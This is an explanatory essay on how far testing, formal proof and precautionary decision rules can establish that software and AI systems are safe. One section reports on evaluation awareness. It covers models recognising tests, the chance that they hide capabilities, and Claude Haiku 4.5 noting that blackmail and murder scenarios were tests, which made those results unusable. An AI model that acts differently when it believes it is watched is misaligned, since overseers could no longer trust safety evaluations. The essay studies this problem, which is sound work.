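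Engineers might instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Testing does little to show that carefully made versions fail independently. If three versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

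The obstacle is smaller for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 16 days. This helps with equipment such as an emergency shutdown system, provided that testers can reproduce emergencies realistically, but not with an aircraft's flight controls, which run continuously. For systems that run continuously, Butler and Finelli saw only two options and found neither appealing. Society could accept a less demanding target, or engineers could give up trying to demonstrate the target by experiment.

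### How far other evidence can help

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor has no other information about it. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

1,000/(1,000 + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running another billion, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure.

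An assessor who already had good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all of that confidence would have to come from those reasons. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have believed something close to that before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference makes this dependence on prior belief explicit.

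Littlewood and Strigini examined several sources of confidence in a program besides testing. If a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, an assessor who began with no opinion of it should give the next project only an 11 in 12 chance of success. A design may be a small improvement on one that worked, but a change to one part of a program can disturb another. A mathematical proof may contain an error or describe the real world wrongly. Combining these sources supports a stronger claim than any one of them does, but they judged that the improvement would fall far short of what the most demanding targets require.

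Debugging brings diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Large faults tend to appear early, leaving smaller ones that take longer to find and matter less individually. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and in some old systems a repair eventually became as likely to make the program worse as better.

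Extremely reliable software may still be possible. American telephone switches containing complex software reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people learned how reliable the switches were by operating very many of them. Even if engineers built a system that met the most demanding target, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

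Official standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the aviation guidance of the time for relying on good development practice instead of a demonstrated failure rate. Such practice probably makes software safer, but nobody could say by how much.

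In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held, although the practical limits had moved. Much faster and cheaper computers made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The weakest assumption was now often that the test equipment and the automatic check on the answers were reliable. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, correcting readers who thought the 2 of them had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Evidence can support a much stronger claim about a protection system with a few lines of code than about a national air traffic control network.

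Meanwhile the targets had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching improvement in engineers' ability to show that it would meet that target.

### Old faults in well-tested code

A software fault can survive millions of tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security faults in widely used software. One was a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to encode and decode video. Automated tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. Another was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The maintainers have repaired both.

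Running a line of code five million times tests it only under the conditions that occur in those runs. A line that divides one number by another can run correctly any number of times, as long as the second number is never zero. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FFmpeg fault appears only when a file has an extreme structure that ordinary video never approaches. The OpenBSD fault requires a combination of conditions that looks impossible from the code and does not occur in normal network traffic.

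The 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate of the FFmpeg line below about 1 in 1.7 million, but only for inputs like those the testing tools generated. The figure is almost meaningless for an attacker, who chooses the rare input on purpose. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Programmers made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it became a security fault only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. A perfect record before 2010 would have been no evidence about the new version.

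Mythos Preview found these faults by reading the code for possible problems and then running the program to check them. This is close to Dijkstra's advice to examine a program's internal structure. The model can miss faults too, so this method does not guarantee a complete search.

The case of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, is more favourable to testing. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that someone used Mythos to examine the program's roughly 176,000 lines of code. The analysis listed five "confirmed" security faults. The curl team accepted only one, of low severity, along with about twenty other bugs. The model found no problems in the most heavily tested parts of the program. Developers had already tested curl for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 repairs in the previous eight to ten months.

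The search was so capable, and found so little, that it is good evidence the earlier work had removed many faults. It is weaker evidence about how many remain. Stenberg did not think the search had found the last of them, and more reports from security researchers arrived while he was drafting the article.

### Testing AI models

Language models, which generate text in response to text, are much harder to test than a multiplier because people can type anything into them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different twenty-word messages, and although most are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a message that got a harmless answer in testing could get a harmful one the next time someone sends it.

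In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of messages, while models in public use process billions a day. If a developer sees no harmful answers in 1,000 realistic tests, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 under the 3/*n* rule. At a billion messages a day, that rate would produce up to three million harmful answers daily.

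Jones and colleagues try to predict the rare failures that such tests miss. They estimate the probability that each test message will produce a harmful answer, even when the model almost always answers safely. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict how high the worst probabilities would be in a larger set of messages. When they used 900 messages to predict the risk from 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

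This gets more information from each test than recording only a pass or fail. But the method assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages, and the experiments on misuse did not include attackers who adapt after a refusal. In most of these experiments the researchers measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which is only a rough substitute for judging whether an answer would help someone do harm. They also extended their forecasts by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a thousand messages to a billion would require a factor of a million. Like the curve that Butler and Finelli extended from the first six repairs, the forecast may fail beyond the range where it has been checked.

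Unlike a multiplier or aircraft software, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It undermines the assumption that tests resemble real use. More tests of the same kind do not help, because even a million harmless answers may show only how the model behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

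*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that the model always rates a record of a test as more test-like than a record of real use. In each of the three families of commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

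These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from those of any one company's users. Nobody has checked whether the models answered honestly. A model that concealed its ability would score too low, so its score might not be an upper bound.

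Other researchers count how often models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. The difference suggests that recognition depends heavily on the test. These counts give only a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six openly published models and found that some layers in each model distinguished tests from real use.

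A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes how the model behaves. Test results could be too favourable if the model behaves well because it expects someone to check, or too unfavourable if it behaves badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. This is reassuring about that model, but it does not show that the effects would stay modest in a more capable one or in situations that the company did not test.

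Evaluators have already discounted some results for this reason. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results from tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a similar real situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the evaluation to be reliable.

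Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easily a model can recognise each test and publish the figure with the test results. Readers of a safety case could then see which results come from tests the model could probably identify. The gap in knowledge would remain, but readers would be less likely to overlook it because the model had passed many tests.

### What testing is good for

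A 1997 University of Washington lecture calls Dijkstra's observation accurate "but largely immaterial", because testing aims to build confidence, even in safety-critical applications. This is right for modest claims. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure support 95% confidence that a protection system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and about 30,000 support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Testing can provide much of the evidence where such a claim is enough, so Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to design the surrounding plant or vehicle so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software, for example by adding a simple, separate safety system.

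Testing is also one of the best ways to find faults, and the repairs to curl probably made it safer even though nobody knows how many bugs remain. Engineers learn most from tests aimed at a particular doubt. If they doubt that an insulin pump is accurate at children's doses, they will learn more from a few hundred measurements at those doses than from another million at adult doses.

No number of passed tests can rule out that a system will deliver an overdose, but one confirmed overdose is enough to show that it can. An organisation can therefore decide before testing which failures would make it restrict or halt the system, and it can act on such a failure without knowing the failure rate.

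## Can mathematical proof close the gap?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about a program's structure because they could never test every input, and proof is the most rigorous form of that reasoning. A proof can cover every input, but only for the property in the specification, and only if its assumptions are true.

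### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It keeps a counter *k* and a running total, both starting at 0. On each pass it raises *k* by 1 and adds the new *k* to the total, and it stops when *k* reaches *n*. The programmer claims that the total always equals *k*(*k* + 1)/2 between passes.

This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true before a pass, the pass adds *k* + 1, and the total becomes

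*k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2,

which is the same formula for the new value of the counter. The formula therefore holds after every pass, and the final total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. Two short checks have covered infinitely many inputs.

The proof assumes that numbers can grow without limit. On a machine that stores the total in 32 bits, the program gives a wrong answer whenever *n* is 92,682 or more, because the total no longer fits. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes the same mistake in informal proofs of binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list.

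Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably by hand, so engineers write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). The assistant's core, called the kernel, checks every step. AI models can now write many of these proofs. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that nobody has to trust the model, because a working kernel rejects an incorrect proof.

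One example is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The number of possible inputs of that size has about 2.6 billion digits, so tests could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### Errors in the specification

That theorem would also be true of a program that did nothing, because if "compressing" and "decompressing" both left the data unchanged, the original would always come back. The program does compress data, and other theorems about it have been proved, but the example shows that a valid proof can establish less than its users need.

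Computer Things gives the real example of leftpad, a small program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a chosen length. Volunteers have proved several versions correct, but the proofs concern the length that the computer counts. A Hebrew letter with vowel marks takes up one place on the screen but counts as several characters, so the proved Lean version adds too few dashes in front of it. Users want the text to look aligned, which is hard to express in mathematics.

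Many safety properties depend on more than the software. Engineers might prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than the programmed dose, but the proof would not cover the siphon effect, which changes the flow of insulin without any command from the software.

As Donaldson notes, a proof checker cannot detect a mistaken specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) gives the example of designers who wrongly trust a component and write that trust into the specification. The proof will then confirm only that the code meets the mistaken specification. The article adds that when existing code fails a new specification, the organisation can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Under pressure to release, weakening it can pass for ordinary engineering judgement. The article therefore recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as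 changes to code.

*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports serious specification bugs in code that other engineers had already verified, and some had lasted for years. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote specifications as well as code and proofs, and independent reviewers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed. Writing a specification still helps, because designers must state early what they are trusting.

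### Faults outside the proof

Engineers often prove only part of a program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent, a Claude model, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of partly random inputs and watches for failures. In 105,823,818 test executions, the agent found no memory fault in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere:

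- The archive reader, which unpacks ZIP files, crashed on a tiny file that gave a false size of several exabytes. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could write past the end of a block of memory. A repair was pending when the author updated the post.

The result is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean's design prevents many memory errors even without a proof, and the unproved archive reader had no such errors of its own. The tests also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back.

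The post compares its result with a 2011 study of compilers, and the study is better evidence. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. The developers of one C compiler, CompCert, had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the code. The researchers tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and found bugs in all of them. Six of the CompCert bugs silently produced wrong translations and were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two others arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

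CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could not find a wrong translation in its newest version. They found faults in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered. This test compared proved code with unproved code that did the same job, and looked for the errors that the proof was supposed to rule out.

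### The trusted base

The fault in Lean's runtime is in the trusted base, which is the software, hardware and assumptions that a proof relies on but does not check. Some trusted base always remains because anything used to check it must also be trusted, just as the reasons for trusting evidence need their own support.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined later faults in CompCert and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last step, which writes out the processor's instructions. The causes were ordinary, such as instructions with so many variants that nobody had tested them all. They also found that the specification of certain instructions was wrong, so someone could have added an improvement to the compiler, proved it correct and still produced wrong code. They suggest that experts pay too much attention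 to exotic parts of the trusted base and too little to routine code that needs more tests.

Engineers can also shrink the trusted base. Framatome uses CompCert to compile software that protects nuclear reactors. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how they replaced a complicated, unproved step for copying memory with a proved one, so that only a much simpler step must be trusted without proof. The new compiler also made the functions they measured run 1.64 times as fast on average. They argue that the change strengthens the safety case, but they still expect engineers to test the whole system.

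Users can enlarge the trusted base without noticing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a false proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a mismatch between a function's mathematical definition and its compiled code, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, which required the reader to trust the compiler too.

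### A forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that deliberately exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

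In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) writes that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the forgery to a small example and reported the flaw, and that the developers posted a fix an hour later. The Lean (2026) release notes give the version numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 repairs an earlier, different kernel flaw |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the forgery |
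| 28 July | Gopinathan reports the flaw, and Lean 4.32.2 repairs it |
| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 includes this repair and several others to the kernel |
| 21 August | Lean 4.33.1 repairs three more flaws that allowed false proofs |

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) stated on 2 August that no stable release yet contained the repair, but Lean's notes date version 4.32.2, which did contain it, to 28 July. The advisory also lists only versions up to 4.31.0 as affected, though users of 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 also needed to upgrade.

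A flaw in the kernel lets someone pass off a false proof, but it does not invalidate genuine machine-checked proofs. Anyone can recheck an existing proof on the repaired version, as Brossard advises. An honest author is also unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident. OpenAI's internal models found the three flaws that Lean repaired in August, and all three required a deliberately constructed input, according to Lean. These flaws therefore matter to people who check proofs from sources they do not trust.

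More flaws are likely. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and AI models are now good at looking for them.

### When two checkers share a fault

Nanoda did not have this flaw, but Brossard took its acceptance of the forgery as a sign that an independent check could not protect against it. According to Lean, the forgery also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda, which Bailey's project had repaired about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an outdated version accepted the forgery. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date.

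In other cases, checkers did share faults. A third checker, lean4lean, had the July flaw because its developers had based the relevant code on the official kernel. Lean warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Even separately written checkers can share a mistake. Lean reports that one of the false proofs from August passed both the official kernel and Nanoda for this reason. The developers believe that lean4lean did not make that mistake, despite its origins.

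The Collatz forgery also shows that two checkers can fail together without sharing a fault. If their faults are unrelated, they will rarely both accept the same honest mistake. But a forger can look for a fault in each checker and build one proof that exploits both, so a second checker protects less against forgery than against accident. It still makes forgery harder, especially if engineers keep the checkers as different as possible. Framatome, for example, bars the program that verifies its generated code from sharing any source code with the program that generates it.

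People can also inspect a suspicious proof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the Collatz forgery could find the cheat. Its two authors have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated false proof of an apparently important result will pass Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, and survive 48 hours of expert attention. One author expects AI training to reward such cheating, while the other expects experts to notice the unusual code it requires.

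### When proof is worth the cost

Proof reduces the assurance deficit but does not close it. Engineers no longer have to wonder whether an untested input will break the proved property, but they still have to ask whether they chose the right property, whether they proved enough of the system, and whether everything the proof takes for granted is true. If they are only 99% confident that all three answers are yes, even a flawless proof cannot by itself justify more than 99% confidence that the system will behave as they need.

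Proving software correct has taken a lot of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and Donaldson reports that its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines. After the developers added one feature, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. But *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the developers found 144 bugs in the C code during verification and 16 during testing. More testing might have found some of the 144, but verification made the developers account for every line. AI is now reducing the work of writing and updating proofs, though people still have to decide what the program should do.

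Proof helps most when engineers can state the dangerous behaviour exactly, the proof covers everything between the input and that behaviour, and the trusted base is small and well tested. It is especially valuable when failures are too rare for testing to reveal, or when attackers choose the inputs. A compiler for a reactor's protection system is a good candidate, because "preserve the meaning of the code" is an exact requirement and a rare wrong translation could disable a safeguard.

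The software that runs a language model may also be suited to mathematical proof. Donaldson and colleagues have begun a project called Keystone to prove that such software correctly computes the model's next word from its inputs and internal numbers. A successful proof would rule out many software faults, but it would not show that the model's answers are harmless, a property that nobody has specified exactly.

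## How much doubt should stop an operation?

Testing and proof do not remove every doubt about a system, so an organisation that stopped whenever it had a doubt would never run anything. If it always waited for an accident before stopping, it would expose the public to faults until one of them caused harm. It therefore has to weigh what will happen if the doubt is justified against the consequences of stopping.

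### Four responses to a doubt

While a system is in service, the organisation that runs it can respond to a doubt in four ways:

- It can continue and record the doubt, with its reasons for accepting it.
- It can keep running the system as before while somebody investigates.
- It can restrict the system, for example by limiting its speed, its users or the places where it works.
- It can halt the system.

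These responses concern what the system does until engineers deal with the gap using one of the four responses in the York method.

In November 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, stopped freeway rides in every state where it offered them, although only California had ordered it to. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard" after a series of incidents in which they entered active construction zones. According to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, the order did not apply in other states, but Waymo stopped freeway rides there too while it evaluated the cars' performance. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and it kept carrying passengers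 on city streets. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo paused freeway rides before its own evaluation had settled whether the cars were dangerous on freeways.

### Who has to prove what

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about a pause because they disagree about who has to produce more of it. Some hold that operators should stop until they have shown that the system is safe. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a danger does not excuse failing to act against it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) quotes a European conference on threats to the seas, which declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

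The history of asbestos, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is a good argument for this position. For a long time nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Operators are also usually best placed to investigate their own systems, but they have a reason not to if they may continue until somebody else proves danger.

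The position can require operators to prove safety only to a chosen threshold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, rather than with certainty, which would be impossible. The dispute is then about where to set the threshold and who decides whether an operator has reached it. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of self-driving commercial vehicles to write a safety case arguing that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. But according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the manufacturers would certify this themselves. They would therefore judge whether they had met their own burden of proof.

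Others hold that an operation should continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous. They can point out that stopping harms people too. Long trials protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good medicines from patients who need them now. If Waymo's claim in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also holds on freeways, a passenger who lost a robotaxi ride and drove instead took a greater risk. This position also protects operators from critics who lose nothing by raising endless doubts. However, it works only if somebody notices the danger in time, which is unlikely when, as with the Medtronic pumps, the system keeps no record of what went wrong.

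A compromise is to agree, before anyone is under pressure to keep the system running, on what people would have to observe before they investigate, restrict or halt it. Sunstein favours a similar gradation in regulation, in which weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* likewise treats precaution as a "continuous variable".

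According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence of danger as grounds for a remedy that is likely to teach people more about the threat. This favours restricting a system over halting it, because a halted system stops producing data. People can't agree in advance on a trigger for a danger that nobody has imagined, but agreeing on other triggers leaves them fewer decisions to make in a hurry.

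### Can precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". He means a principle that requires regulation against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But the regulation usually carries plausible risks of its own. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead people to burn more coal. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and Sunstein doubts that this was clearly better for their health, because relocation can cause anxiety, depression and suicide. Likewise, if nobody can prove that a hospital's computer system is safe to leave on or safe to switch off, the principle forbids both.

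Some defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Many official texts do apply only to severe dangers, but that limit doesn't help when both acting and not acting are severely dangerous. Sunstein also accepts weaker versions, which only allow regulators to act before they are certain.

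The philosopher Daniel Steel takes the objection more seriously in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He rejects the suggestion that the principle should apply only above some minimum level of evidence, because evidence that the precaution is harmful may also reach that level. He also rejects considering only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. Under that rule, surgeons who give antibiotics to prevent infection would ignore the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm.

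Steel's own reply begins with the form that precautionary rules share: if there is a certain amount of evidence for a certain kind of harm, take a certain precaution. People can adjust the amount of evidence, the kind of harm and the precaution. He then requires the precaution to be proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two tests. Under the consistency test, the rule that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

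The rule "if a product might possibly cause a death, withdraw it" fails the consistency test. It requires the withdrawal of an insulin pump, because the pump might have an undiscovered fault, but it also forbids the withdrawal, because a patient who lost the pump might die. A rule that required evidence of a specific fault could pass. Evidence that one model delivered overdoses would justify withdrawing that model, unless there were similar evidence that patients would die when they changed to another treatment. In that case a smaller precaution might still pass, such as Medtronic's warning about how high people wear their pumps. Steel proposes choosing a safety target and then requiring the least evidence that still gives a consistent rule, which makes the rule as cautious as it can be without forbidding the precautions it requires.

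Steel's example is climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he finds little reason to expect an economic catastrophe from it. A rule against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax without forbidding it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Steel never makes clear what a catastrophe is or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The consistency test depends on the answer. For instance, whether the rule forbids shutting down a power station in winter depends on whether a long blackout counts as a catastrophe.

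Steel answers the objection that the precautionary principle always forbids the precautions it recommends. But his tests do not determine how likely a danger must be to justify the cost of stopping, because the efficiency test compares precautions only with one another. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* groups Steel with writers whose versions of the principle can conflict with cost-benefit analysis. An operator who has to choose this week needs some comparison of costs, even if that comparison does not settle the decision.

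### A break-even calculation

Suppose engineers doubt a claim in a safety case and need a fixed number of weeks to investigate. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *L* the expected weekly loss if it is false and the system keeps running, and *C* the weekly cost of halting. Over *T* weeks, running on costs *pLT* on average and halting costs *CT*. The length of the inquiry cancels, so halting is better when

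*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is $50 million and *C* is $5 million, halting is better when *p* is above 0.1, even if the claim is probably true.

Now suppose that a restriction would prevent 80% of the loss and cost $0.5 million a week. The remaining expected loss is 0.2 × 50*p*, or 10*p*, so the total weekly cost in millions is 10*p* + 0.5. Restricting is better than running on when

10*p* + 0.5 < 50*p*, or *p* > 0.0125.

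A full halt is better than the restriction only when

10*p* + 0.5 > 5, or *p* > 0.45.

| Chance that the claim is false | Run on | Restrict | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.25 million | $0.55 million | $5 million | Run on |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $1 million | $5 million | Restrict |
| 20% | $10 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | Restrict |
| 60% | $30 million | $6.5 million | $5 million | Halt |

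A good restriction therefore makes an early response much easier to justify and a full halt much harder. Without the restriction, a 20% doubt would be enough to justify halting the operation. But the 80% estimate may be as uncertain as the claim itself. If the restriction prevented only 40% of the loss, a halt would be better whenever *p* was above 0.15.

The calculation can also show when an investigation is worthwhile. At *p* = 0.5%, continuing to run costs an average of $250,000 a week. If the engineers knew whether the claim was false, they would halt only if it was, at an average cost of 0.005 × $5 million, or $25,000 a week. Settling the question is therefore worth up to $225,000 for each week the system would otherwise run with the doubt, or nearly $12 million over a year. Reviewing the doubt while the system runs can be the right response when the doubt is too small to justify even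 a cheap restriction. Continuing and recording the doubt makes sense when an investigation would cost more than the answer is worth, or when no answer would change what the operator does.

### Where the calculation fails

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. An estimate has to allow for flaws in the argument behind it, as Ord and colleagues' formula does, and past experience may be a poor guide. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate what people learned from earlier driving. Still, a rough estimate is often enough. If one engineer puts *p* at 2% and another at 30%, both should choose the restriction, which has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between 1.25% and 45%. They need a better estimate only if their range crosses one of those limits.

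Some decision rules do not use probabilities. Maximin selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, the worst weekly cost is $50 million for running on, $10.5 million for restricting and $5 million for halting, so maximin selects the halt. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest worst-case extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. If the claim is false, running on costs $45 million more than a halt and restricting costs $5.5 million more. If the claim is true, a halt wastes $5 million, so minimax regret also selects the halt, but narrowly.

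Both rules would give the same answer even if the chance of a fault were one in a billion, so neither suits general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. An operator that loses $5 million a week by halting would probably not meet the last condition.

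Irreversible losses cause a different problem. The calculation assumes that harm builds up week by week until the system stops, but one failure may kill thousands of people. The operator can usually reverse a halt, but not the deaths. People also tend to pay extra to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Sunstein notes that most would accept a certain loss of $20 rather than a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80. An organisation that shares this attitude should halt at a lower *p* than the formula gives. It would have to decide how much lower, and what "irreversible" means. According to the review of Steel's book, he uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, without specifying how long.

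The answer also changes if the loss falls on other people. Suppose the operator would pay only a tenth of the damage. Its own *L* would then be $5 million, the same as the cost of a halt, so it would never gain by halting, however likely the fault. It would choose the restriction only once *p* reached 12.5%, ten times the figure for society as a whole. Liability laws that make operators pay for the harm they cause can reduce this difference, but they cannot compensate people who have died. It is also questionable whether an operator may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it and receive none of the benefit, even if the total gains exceed the total losses.

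Finally, halting may be dangerous. If stopping a system would cause $20 million a week of harm to people who depend on it, the full cost of a halt rises to $25 million, and *p* must be above 0.5 to justify it. If the harm were more than $45 million a week, halting would cost more than it saved even if the claim were certainly false. This example illustrates Sunstein's objection, which applies to many medical devices, power grids and air traffic control systems. Operators of such systems need to prepare a safe restriction or backup before a doubt arises.

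### Measurements that reopen the argument

A trigger requires something to measure. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

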